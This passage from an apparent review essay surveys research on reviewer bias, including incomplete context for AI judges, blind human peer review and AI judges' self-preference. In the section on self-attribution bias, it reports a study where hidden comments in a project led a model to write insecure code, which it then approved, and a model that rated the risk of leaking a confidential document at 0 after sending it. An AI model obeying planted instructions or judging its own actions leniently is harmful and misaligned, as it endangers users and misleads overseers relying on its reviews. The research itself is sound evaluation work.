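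A study of code review suggests that supplying more material can still make reviews worse. In *SWE-PRBench*, Deepak Kumar (2026) sorted problems that human reviewers had raised according to whether the evidence was in the changed lines, elsewhere in the same file, or in other files. Eight models then reviewed the changes with three levels of context. All eight got worse as the context grew, although wider context should have helped with the second and third kinds of problem. *SWE-PRBench* attributes this to extra text diluting the models' attention. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (a token is roughly a short word). With so little added, the prompts may have left out the lines that mattered.

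*AACR-Bench* (2026), another test of code review, describes a failure of that sort. An automatic search had retrieved code unrelated to the problem, and the model could reliably catch only errors visible in the change itself, such as spelling and style mistakes. The paper proposes letting the reviewer look up what it needs as it goes.

### When the supplied material has gaps

Developers sometimes give a judge a list of the documents still in force, so it can tell whether an answer relies on an outdated one. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when the list is incomplete. They used internet technical standards, whose publisher records which have replaced which. Each judge saw an answer that cited a replaced standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards.

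Four AI judges caught nearly every outdated citation when given a complete list, as a simple lookup program would have. Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the list, so that it showed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The judges still had the evidence in the texts, but they relied on the list and missed errors they had caught from the texts alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from catching 23 of the 24 errors to catching 1, GPT-5.5 from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the smaller Gemma 4 from 13 to 0.

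Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not bring back the lost catches. Warning the judges that the list might omit replacements worked much better, with 22 catches for Gemini, 23 for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Claude, though only 5 for Gemma. It also brought back false alarms about standards that a later document had updated but not replaced. The warning seems to have made the judges go back to reading the texts, with the same strengths and weaknesses as before.

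### When a model acts on the verdict

Missing material does more damage when the proposer revises its work in response to the review. Kumar and colleagues measured this with 1,080 replies to requests with a total of 1,664 checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The judge reported problems, the model that had written the reply revised it, and a program counted how many requirements the new version met.

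| What the proposer received | Requirements met after one revision |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before revision) | 84% |
| Report from a judge without the requirements | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Report from a judge with the requirements | 88% |
| Exact list of failed requirements | 90% |

When the model revised using the uninformed judge's reports, it fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. When it was told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 broken requirements as unmet, and the rest broke as side effects of other edits. On a smaller sample, the share of requirements met fell with each round, from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68%.

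That judge saw neither the requirements nor the user's request, an unusually severe handicap. In a follow-up, the judge saw the request without the requirements, much as it would if they were in separate developer instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

Adding the requirements removed the harm but did little more, since the difference between 88% and 87% is within the noise. Results on other tasks were mixed. On arithmetic problems, simply telling the model to revise did the most harm, reducing correct solutions from 88% to 69%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, informed reports improved results on all three tasks that Kumar and colleagues tried, while uninformed reports made them worse.

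### Novelty and prior work

A reviewer must compare an idea with earlier work to judge whether it is new, but nobody can give the reviewer all the earlier work. Ballantyne and Celniker call judging novelty an "interestingness task", and developers give AI judges a search tool most often for this task.

In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (October 2026), Li and Chen reported a small pilot, with three starting ideas, that compared ways of improving a research idea. One method required every revision to cite the finding that had prompted it. The judge repeatedly held those citations against the idea, objecting for example that a paper "which B cites itself" had already reported its main hypothesis. It gave higher marks for novelty to bolder claims that nobody had checked against the literature. Searching may not solve this problem, since the proposer lost marks for supplying material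 the reviewer needed.

They then ran a larger test with 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained an idea that researchers had gone on to carry out and an untested AI rewrite of the same starting point. A judge that read only the text found the researchers' version more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrite more novel in 3. When the judge also had retrieved literature, it favored the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 9. (In the remaining pairs, the verdict changed with the order of presentation.) The judge's explanations suggest that the shift occurred because the researchers' claims were specific enough for the search to find similar work, whereas several of the rewrites' claims were too general to match anything. The judge accepted those general claims. Li and Chen therefore recommend that a judge record a claim as unsupported when the search finds no match. The shift rests on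 few pairs, and nobody established independently which idea in each pair was more novel. Still, judges made the same mistake with the incomplete list of standards, when they took the lack of a relevant entry to mean that there was no problem.

A larger study, *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness. It compared research papers that human reviewers had agreed were original with papers that reviewers had agreed were not, and with ideas from an AI model. Giving six AI judges five related abstracts helped some by up to 16 points and left others unchanged or worse. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had recognised a new combination of two concepts, but after seeing a paper on each concept it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients.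 In another, it had correctly called an idea a broad mix of known components, then reversed its verdict because none of the five abstracts contained that mix.

A newer model with unlimited literature search scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 given five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. The models differed as well as the search, so this comparison doesn't show that searching did harm. The wording of the question had a far larger effect than retrieval. GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs that included an AI-generated idea fell by 52.6 points when the prompt no longer said that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not.

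Judges can also err in how they weigh prior work once they have it. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gave models the related papers and a rating scale, and found that the models almost always credited an idea with some novelty, even when it had none. Human experts also disagree about novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts agreed on which research question was less obvious only 60% of the time, and experts and AI judges agreed as little as 22% of the time. On present evidence, AI reviewers are better used to find the closest earlier work and describe the overlap than to decide whether an idea is new.

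### Deriving the minimum input

A designer can work out the minimum input for a review as follows.

1. Write down each error the review should catch, as specifically as possible. "The summary gives a figure that is not in the report" is more useful than "the summary is inaccurate".
2. For each error, imagine two situations in which the work is word for word the same but is right in one and wrong in the other. Whatever differs between them is what the reviewer needs. If no such pair exists, the work alone is enough.
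3. Supply that material in its original wording. If it is long, select the parts closest to the work's claims, and keep the rest within reach for checking omissions. Make sure that no earlier step deletes it.
4. Use a reference answer as evidence only where one answer is correct, or where the reviewer is comparing two responses and has instructions for using it.
5. Tell the reviewer what may be missing from the material, and have it report "not found" separately from "no problem". Require a citation for each complaint.
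6. Leave out any document that no error on the list calls for.
7. If the necessary material is unavailable, take that error off the reviewer's list and give it to someone who has the material. Don't let a model revise its work on complaints that the reviewer had no means of checking.

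## Hiding the author from human reviewers

Reviewers seldom need to know an author's name, but it may be a clue to something they can't check, such as whether a laboratory took its measurements as carefully as it says. Editors and conference organizers have tested how names affect reviewers by having people review the same papers with and without them.

### One paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper whose two authors differed greatly in prominence. Vernon Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so reviewers could not be reacting to a difference between institutions. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited some 3,300 researchers to review the paper and showed each one either Smith's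 name, Inoua's name or no name. No draft was online for reviewers to look up.

In the main comparison, reviewers saw the author's name only on the manuscript, after they had agreed to review, so the name could not affect who took part.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
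| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

These recommendations matter to authors because, in earlier years, 93% of the manuscripts this journal sent back for revision after the first round were later published.

In two further groups, the invitation named an author, and this changed who agreed to review. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named no one, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they accepted also judged it less harshly than those who found out later. Inoua still did worse than an anonymous author, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. A little-known author may therefore lose less from ordinary single-blind review than the table suggests.

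The table can't show which group judged this paper most accurately, because nobody has an independent measure of its quality and a reviewer might reasonably expect more of a Nobel laureate.

Reviewers' answers to narrower questions are harder to defend. When the journal asked whether the data supported the paper's conclusions, reviewers who saw Smith's name agreed more strongly than those who saw no name, and those who saw Inoua's agreed less strongly, although the data and conclusions were identical. This is one of the vigilance tasks for which Ballantyne and Celniker consider names irrelevant, and the reviewers had the evidence in front of them.

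### Conferences that reviewed papers both ways

A Nobel laureate is an extreme case. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested more ordinary differences in prestige at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The organizers showed authors' names and affiliations to only half of the reviewers, chosen at random. Each paper went to two reviewers from each half, so the experiment didn't give any author an advantage.

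Reviewers who saw names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top institutions. Tomkins and colleagues report the differences as odds multipliers of 1.63 for a famous author, 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company. A paper with an even chance of a favorable review without names would have about a 62%, 61% or 68% chance with them, respectively. By the same arithmetic, Smith's name multiplied the finance paper's odds of avoiding rejection by about 3.2, compared with no name.

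The difference in verdicts at the conference could, however, come partly from who reviewed which papers. Reviewers there bid for papers before the organizers assigned them, and those who saw names bid for 22% fewer papers and favored papers from top institutions. A reviewer who saw a famous author's name may have asked for the paper out of admiration for the author's earlier work, while a blind reviewer may have asked for it because of the topic. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and other researchers have since questioned the experiment's design and statistical methods. Huber and colleagues avoided the selection problem with their anonymous invitations and still found a large effect.

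*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, by Timothy Pleskac and three colleagues, compared the two systems on fairness, reliability (whether reviewers agree) and validity (whether scores predict how the work turns out). The study used 530 submissions to the annual conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. Over 100 reviewers took part, half of them blind to authors' names, and each submission had at least three reviewers of each kind, according to *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

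The results on fairness were mixed. Reviewers who saw names favored submissions with senior coauthors and marked down Asian first authors relative to white ones. But they also favored first authors who were PhD students or research scientists, so hiding names removed that advantage. Male first authors scored slightly higher than female ones under both systems, and the gap was wider when names were hidden. An earlier version of the paper suggests that blinding can hurt a disadvantaged group because reviewers who don't know that an author belongs to it can't make allowances.

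Evidence on gender is mixed elsewhere too. At the web search conference, papers with a female author had 0.78 times the odds of a favorable review when reviewers could see names, but the difference could be due to chance. When Tomkins and colleagues combined this result with those of six other experiments, the disadvantage became statistically significant. Evidence supports blinding against prestige bias much more consistently than blinding against gender bias.

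The two systems agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions. Names may not explain most of that difference, because reviewers disagree a great deal anyway. Tomkins and colleagues cite an experiment at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, which sent some papers through two parallel reviews. The results implied that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first had chosen. Pleskac said that variability between reviewers was by far the largest effect in the data, and suggested drawing lots among the best-rated submissions.

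Neither system's scores were clearly more valid. Scores from both predicted eventual publication about equally well, and they also predicted the judged quality of a subset of poster presentations. Among submissions accepted as talks, neither the scores nor the authors' characteristics predicted how good the talk was, how many people came or how many questions they asked. Pleskac and colleagues recommend hiding authors' names because showing them risks favoring some people without noticeably improving the verdicts.

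### Do blind reviewers miss good papers?

*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, by the economist Haruka Uchida (2025), is the most direct test of whether hiding names loses useful information. Uchida ran the experiment at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference that received 657 submissions in late 2019. She randomly assigned 119 reviewers to see authors' names and 126 not to. Each submission then went to two reviewers of each kind, chosen at random within its subfield, which removed the bidding problem. Reviewers knew that all the scores counted toward acceptance. Five years later, Uchida looked up how often each paper, accepted or rejected, had been cited and where it had appeared.

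Reviewers scored each submission from 1 to 10. They saw a title, a 300-word description and a two-page summary, but not the full paper. Reviewers who weren't blinded also saw the authors' names and had to infer everything else about them.

| Average score | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions by non-students | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Submissions by students | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| Submissions from top-20 institutions | 6.41 | 6.12 |
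| Submissions from lower-ranked institutions | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Showing reviewers the names raised the scores of established applicants and left other scores almost unchanged. This still hurt students, because they were competing for a limited number of places. If the conference had relied only on reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than comparable non-students, compared with 1 point if it had relied only on blind reviewers. Blinding would hardly have changed the gap between institutions at the conference's actual acceptance rate of 61%, but it would have reduced the gap from 17 points to about 7 if only 30% of submissions had been accepted.

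The effects on scores are less certain than these figures may suggest. After Uchida corrected for testing four traits at once, the probability of seeing a change this large by chance was 7% for the student gap and 18% for institutions. The student effect was also the reverse of what Pleskac and colleagues found, so organizers can't assume that showing names always hurts beginners.

To see how well the scores tracked quality, Uchida ranked all the papers by score and by later citations. A paper 10 percentile points higher in score was on average 2.6 points higher in citations, whether or not the reviewers saw names. For publication, weighted by the journal's standing, the figure was 2.2 points for blind reviewers and 1.8 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

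The two systems would have accepted somewhat different papers, though. Blind review would have rejected about 30% of the papers accepted by reviewers who saw names. Uchida estimates that about 25 of those 30 percentage points reflect the quirks of individual reviewers, and only the rest reflects a systematic effect of the names. The two sets of accepted papers were of similar quality by the later measures. Across most acceptance rates, Uchida could rule out that blinding lowered citations by more than 5 per accepted paper. Since the average submission had about 26 citations, a modest loss is still possible.

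Hiding the institution removed little information about future citations, because most of what it would have indicated was already visible in the two-page summary. Papers from lower-ranked institutions received about 12 fewer citations than papers from the top 20. Among papers with equal blind scores, the difference was about 2 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Uchida found no sign that blinding made reviewers careless or less likely to agree. Blind reviewers wrote comments of similar length to those of reviewers who saw names, and those who answered a later question reported spending about the same time on each submission. Two blind reviewers agreed with each other about as well as two who saw names, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.26. Information Matters' *Does Double Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias* (2022) describes a different comparison, in which reviewers disagreed significantly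 more once names were hidden. That would not by itself show that the blind reviewers were worse, because two people who both defer to a famous name will agree whether or not the paper is good.

Uchida returned to the conference in 2024 to find out what reviewers had been using the names for. Reviewers there predicted how many citations each submission would receive, whether it would be published, and how engaging the talk would be. Their doubts about students' talks accounted for much of the student gap. They also expected students' papers to receive about 5 fewer citations than comparable papers by others. The actual difference in the first experiment was less than 1, though the reviewers' error could be due to chance. Neither kind of belief explained the preference for top institutions, which may be simple favoritism. These findings explain the earlier results only if reviewers in 2024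 thought much as those in 2019 had.

The conference's instructions asked reviewers to score significance, originality, clarity and relevance. Reviewers who saw names seem to have also guessed from the author's career stage how good the talk would be. A conference has good reason to care about that, but Uchida had no ratings of the talks to check the guesses against. At the judgment and decision making conference, which had such ratings, authors' characteristics did not predict them.

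### What citations can show about quality

Citations show whether other researchers found a paper worth mentioning, not whether it is correct. People also cite papers to dispute them, and a fabricated result can collect citations for years before anyone exposes it. Uchida's experiment therefore provides little evidence on one of the main reasons for wanting names, which is to help reviewers judge whether a paper can be trusted. In *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, the computer scientist Nihar Shah (2023) lists what reviewers in theoretical computer science say names are useful for, such as looking harder at authors with a history of bad science and gaining confidence in a proof too difficult to check. If one submission in 200 came from an author with a known record of fabrication, missing it would barely affect the average citation count.

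People who cite papers also see the names on them. If they overvalue well-known authors, citations will follow reputation as well as quality, and reviewers who saw names should be better at predicting them. Those reviewers still did no better, which strengthens Uchida's result.

The figures for gender show the same problem. Among papers with equal blind scores, those with a female applicant (the person who submits the paper and would present it) received about 11 fewer citations. A reviewer who marked down every woman's submission would therefore have predicted citations better. That reviewer might not have judged quality better, though, because researchers may cite women's work less readily than men's of the same quality, and citation counts can't show whether they do.

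Acceptance itself could also bring citations by giving a paper an audience. The conference gave blind scores twice the weight of the others in choosing papers, so any such boost would have made the blind reviewers' judgments look better than they were. Uchida compared papers just above and just below the cut-off and found no significant effect of acceptance on later citations. Uchida also found that the main result held after reducing the citation counts of accepted papers to allow for a possible boost, and after excluding papers whose acceptance depended on which scores counted.

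Finally, the reviewers judged two pages of early work, while the citations were to whatever the authors had developed from it up to five years later. Both kinds of score predicted citations only weakly. Taylor and Yildirim's model would suggest that names are especially useful when reviewers have so little to read, but here they didn't help. Reviewers of a full paper also check different things, including data and methods that a summary leaves out, and the experiment doesn't show how useful names would be for that.

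### Anonymous code review at Google

Unlike most reviewers of papers, programmers who review code usually work with the author and often need to discuss the code with them. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, tried hiding authors' names at Google. Their browser extension blacked out the author's name in the company's review tool and its emails. Reviewers could reveal the name with a button, and the extension logged each use. The researchers randomly assigned volunteer engineers to anonymous or ordinary review. In 2019, 300 engineers reported on 5,217 anonymous reviews, and 95 others reported on 1,935 ordinary ones.

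After each review, the researchers asked the reviewer who the author was. In ordinary reviews, reviewers named the right person 77% of the time, usually because they recognized the part of the code or the kind of change, or had already talked to the author. Google also has "readability" reviews, which check that code follows good practice in its programming language. It assigns these at random from a queue that can hold hundreds of reviewers, and those reviewers named the author only 5% of the time. Academic papers are closer to readability reviews. Shah cites a study of three conferences with anonymized papers, in which reviewers offered no guess in 70% to 86% of reviews.

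The extension did not measurably slow reviewers down. The typical review lengthened from 3.5 to 4.4 minutes among engineers using it and from 4.1 to 4.5 minutes in the comparison group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Even so, 55% of the engineers expected that using it regularly at Google would slow them down.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured review quality by counting rollbacks, which are changes that engineers later undo, often because something broke. Rollbacks were no more likely for changes reviewed with the author hidden than for changes the same engineers reviewed shortly before or after the study. This measure is coarse, since a poor review can let through confusing code that nobody rolls back. A third of the reviewers who answered a question about the benefits of anonymous review said they read the code more thoroughly when they couldn't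 rely on the author's expertise or standing.

The comparisons of time and quality are also weaker tests of blinding than they look, because in most ordinary reviews the "blind" reviewer knew who the author was. The study did not measure whether blinding reduced bias, which Murphy-Hill and colleagues say would probably take a larger experiment. They asked authors whether the review had been as fair as they expected. For ordinary reviews, about 93% in each group reported no difference, but an author can't easily tell whether someone else would have had an easier time with the same code.

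They recommend that organizations wanting to try anonymous code review use a tool that shows the author's time zone from the start, so reviewers know when to expect an answer. The tool should let a reviewer reveal the author's name when necessary, and should reveal it to everyone once the reviewer has approved the change, so people still learn what their colleagues are working on. They also suggest starting where reviewers know little about the change beforehand, as in readability reviews or contributions from newcomers to an open-source project.

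### Needing the name, or a fact behind it

The extension logged button presses in 47 reviews, or about 1 in 110. Reviewers needed to know the author in more reviews than that, but most of them already knew. They explained why they had pressed the button in 53 written answers, sometimes giving more than one reason. The last column of the table suggests alternatives that might have met the need, though the study did not test them.

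| Reason for revealing the name | Answers | What might have served instead |
|---|---|---|
| To get background to the change | 10 | A fuller description from the author |
| To see whether the author was one of the people who should know about the change | 8 | An automatic comparison with the list of those people |
| To check that the author had permission | 7 | An automatic permission check, in most cases |
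| To contact the author | 6 | Anonymous messages through the review tool |
| To see whether the author needed background from the reviewer | 5 | A note on how well the author knows this code |
| To open a link that the extension had blacked out by mistake | 5 | A better extension |
| To judge how much the author knew | 3 | The same note |
| To thank the author | 2 | The name, after the review |
| Curiosity | 2 | Nothing |
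| Unclear | 13 | |

In most of these cases, the name helped because it reminded the reviewer of something they already knew, such as last week's conversation about the bug, or that the author worked in Zurich and had gone home. A written description or a time zone helps every reviewer, including a new colleague who would have learned nothing from the name.

The main exception is a change that grants someone permissions. One reviewer was looking at a change in which the author had added themselves to the list of people who control a piece of code, and the extension had blacked out the addition. The reviewer needed the name because the decision to grant control may depend on whether the author is the head of the team or a summer intern. No general fact about the author can fully replace the name when the reviewer has to decide whether that particular person should have control.

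The reasons Shah collects can be sorted the same way. A reviewer who wants to know whether two similar papers come from the same group only needs to know whether the authors match, which an editor or a program can report without naming them. Someone who trusts a difficult proof because of who wrote it is relying on the name instead of checking the proof, so a second reader who can follow it would be better. A history of bad science is information about a particular person, but an editor who knows of it can ask for the raw data without telling the reviewer why.

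Correcting a bias already in the evidence sometimes requires knowing a person's identity. If interviewers habitually score men five points too high, anyone correcting the scores has to know which candidates are men. University of Amsterdam's *Bias is not colour blind* (2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 3,621 participants, in which hiring managers could choose whether to see a candidate's gender or race. Fear of appearing biased often kept them from using the information, although they needed it to correct the scores. In the interview example, someone else could subtract the five points from the men's scores first, so that the manager could choose from the corrected scores without knowing which candidates are men.

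Replacing a name with facts about the author can still reveal who the author is. Some Google reviewers worked it out from whether the change needed an owner's approval, and each extra fact makes the author easier to identify. A fact can also reintroduce the bias that blinding was meant to remove. At Cosyne, much of what reviewers inferred from a name seems to have been career stage. The Google engineers appear to have recognized this risk. They mostly wanted the tool to show an author's time zone and whether the author was on the reviewer's team, but more of them opposed showing the author's seniority or years at the company than supported it.

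## Telling an AI reviewer who wrote the work

A developer can leave the author's name out of an AI reviewer's prompt, but the reviewer may still have a clue, because the style of the work may resemble its own. If the developer asks for the review in the same conversation that produced the work, the work also appears as the reviewer's own earlier reply. The name, the style and the place in the conversation affect the verdict differently, and leaving out the name removes only the first of these effects.

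### One document, six filenames

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested the effect of a stated label alone by changing only the filename. The texts were four unpublished pieces by Popov: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample exam answer and an extract from a book. Three current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, marked the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. The filename was either Document.md or one that named Chen, Sergey, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the author, such as Document_from_Chen.md. Each model marked every document under every filename 152 times, for 10,944 calls in all.

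The table shows how much each kind of name changed the average mark, compared with the file that had no name. The figures follow from Popov's estimates.

| Judge | "Sergey" | "Chen" | An AI model's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.16 |

Naming a person as the author slightly raised the marks from all three judges. Naming an AI model raised Claude's marks and lowered Gemini's, and the judges did not consistently favor models from their own families. Shifts of this size look harmless on a ten-point scale.

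But the averages hide much larger shifts on individual documents. On average, Claude marked documents 0.10 points lower when they carried its own name than when they carried a rival's. The differences by document were −0.56 (book), −0.49 (chess), −0.09 (assignment) and +0.75 (exam answer). The average is small only because the exam answer's gain cancels most of the other documents' losses. Ignoring direction, the shift averaged nearly 0.5 points per document. Making more calls would only measure the same average more precisely, so it wouldn't reveal these shifts.

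The largest difference in marks between two filenames for the same document was 0.85 points, when Claude marked the book extract. Claude's average marks for the best and worst documents differed by only 1.9 points, so changing the filename could shift a mark by almost half that much.

A label that added the same amount to every score would only have the effect of moving the threshold. A shift that depends on the document is worse, because it can change which draft ranks highest and so damage discrimination too. Popov estimated how much of the label-related variation in marks was the same for every document, and found about 60% for GPT and Gemini but under 20% for Claude. These estimates came from four documents, too few to be firm, so Popov repeated the test on 90 AI-written texts, and the shares barely changed.

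The effect also depended on how the text reached the model. When Popov pasted the exam answer into a prompt through an outside service, adding Claude's name raised the mark Claude gave by 0.69 points. In a smaller trial with Claude's own software, the same label made no difference to the mark for pasted text but lowered it by 0.28 points when Claude opened the document as a file. A label effect measured in one system may therefore not hold in another.

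### When the label changes the question

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested source labels on political and social opinions. Four older models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, under ten descriptions of the source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no source given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese, by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics.

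One statement argued for recognizing Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek's model gave it 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. With the nationality added, the model judged whether the opinion suited the speaker instead of doing its task, which was to judge the opinion.

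Popov found a much smaller effect. Two judges scored documents from "Chen" about 0.05 points below documents from "Sergey", and the third scored them equally. But a name is a weaker cue than a stated country, and judgments of writing quality leave less room for nationality bias than judgments about Taiwan.

*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the published version, adds that most of the models agreed slightly less with a text when told another AI had written it. It suggests running an evaluation twice, once with the source given and once without. Given Popov's results, a developer who does this should compare the two verdicts for each piece of work as well as the two averages.

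### Recognizing its own style

Even after every label is removed, a reviewer can still see the style. The best-known early work on this is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They found that the better a model was at recognizing its own text, the more it favored that text. Other researchers proposed familiarity as a simpler cause. A language model's own output is bound to be among the text it finds most predictable, and it might give predictable text higher marks without knowing who wrote it.

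Familiarity seems to explain only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) took the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable and compared its verdicts on its own outputs with those on others'. Self-preference persisted on coding problems, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 would mean none), but almost disappeared on health questions, at 1.03. The judges also favored their own outputs more when they correctly identified them.

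Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may choose its own answer for other reasons. A strong model's answer may simply be better, and a judge that can't solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer as readily as for another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing how a judge voted on its own answers with how it voted on another model's. After the correction, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

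Another approach is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even the Qwen model, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect.

Popov's 90 AI-written texts allow a comparison between the effects of style and labels. With no author named, GPT-6.1 Sol gave texts from its own family 0.34 points more than its strictness and the writer's usual scores would predict. Gemini gave its family 0.55 more, and Claude gave its family 0.28 less. On the same texts, replacing a rival's name with the judge's own added only 0.02 points for GPT and Claude and 0.16 for Gemini. These judges therefore responded more to something in the text itself than to the label.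 A judge could favor its family's texts without recognizing them, because they may be written in the style it prefers.

### "Your own selection"

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style entirely by having models select sentences instead of writing stories. They gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story, and asked them to pick the 20 that would work best together. Each model did this 30 times. The models then judged one another's selections for originality, coherence and two other qualities on a seven-point scale.

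The selections had no wording of their own, but a simple program could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. So if familiar choices were enough to produce self-preference, it could have appeared in the judges' decisions.

With no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It disappeared when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. They also found no significant average effect when they kept all ten judges but allowed the degree of self-preference to differ between them. Self-preference varied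 considerably around that average, so individual judges may still have been biased.

Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one made by the judge itself and one by another model. They described each to the judge, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model".

| Who really made the selection | Average score when called the judge's own | Average score when called another model's |
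|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The judges scored work about 0.43 points higher when told it was theirs than when told it was not, and the true source made no difference. Compared with their earlier blind scores, six of the ten judges both raised scores for work they were told was theirs and lowered scores for work they were told was not. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

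The effect was smaller in a task closer to ordinary review, where the ten models wrote research proposals and another model rewrote them all in one style. Telling a judge that a proposal was its own raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Germani and Spitale had found that three of their four models agreed less with statements they were told they had written. So telling a model that it wrote the work can change its verdict, but a developer can't rely on the change going in a particular direction.

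### Reviewing an action it has just taken

AI agents often check their own work. For example, a developer may ask a coding agent whether a change is safe in the same conversation where the agent wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes the reviewer more lenient. Ten models judged code and other actions, presented either in a new conversation as a user's submission or as the model's own output, in an earlier reply or in the same reply as the rating.

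In one test, a model rated code changes that either passed or failed a set of automatic checks. When it rated them in a new conversation, a randomly chosen passing change had a 99% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen failing one. That fell to 92% when the model rated its own change as a follow-up, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in a single reply. Ratings rose more for failing changes than for passing ones, so the model became worse at telling them apart as well as more lenient.

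In another test, Khullar and colleagues used comments hidden in a software project to tell the model to write insecure code, and kept the cases where it obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the resulting change when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after sending the document. Letting a model reason more before answering did not consistently help.

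Simply telling a model "you wrote this" had a much smaller effect. Different statements about authorship usually changed a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The shift of 0.20 that Chae and colleagues found on research proposals would fit within that range. Both studies can be right if a stated label has a small effect and the model's own preceding action has a large one.

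In the coding test, Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's code as if the reviewer had written it, and the reviewer's ratings still separated good changes from bad ones as well as before. The reviewer was lenient mostly when it really had written the code. Developers can easily miss this problem because they usually test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples written by someone else. Such a test would overstate how well the reviewer judges its own work. As a simple remedy, Khullar and colleagues suggest copying the action into a new conversation and asking for the review there. They tested short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long projects is unknown.

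### Author rank in AI peer review

A label such as "senior researcher" also suggests how good the work is likely to be. In several experiments, researchers attached such labels to papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) and *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers favored high-ranking authors, while *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found almost no effect. The experiments differ in several ways.

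| | Papers | Reviewers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | 252 | Nine older models, several of them small | University, career stage or publication record |
| Zhao and colleagues | 600 | Five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI | A description of the author's standing |
| Alharbi | 165 | Two older open-weight models | A highly ranked institution or an invented obscure one |

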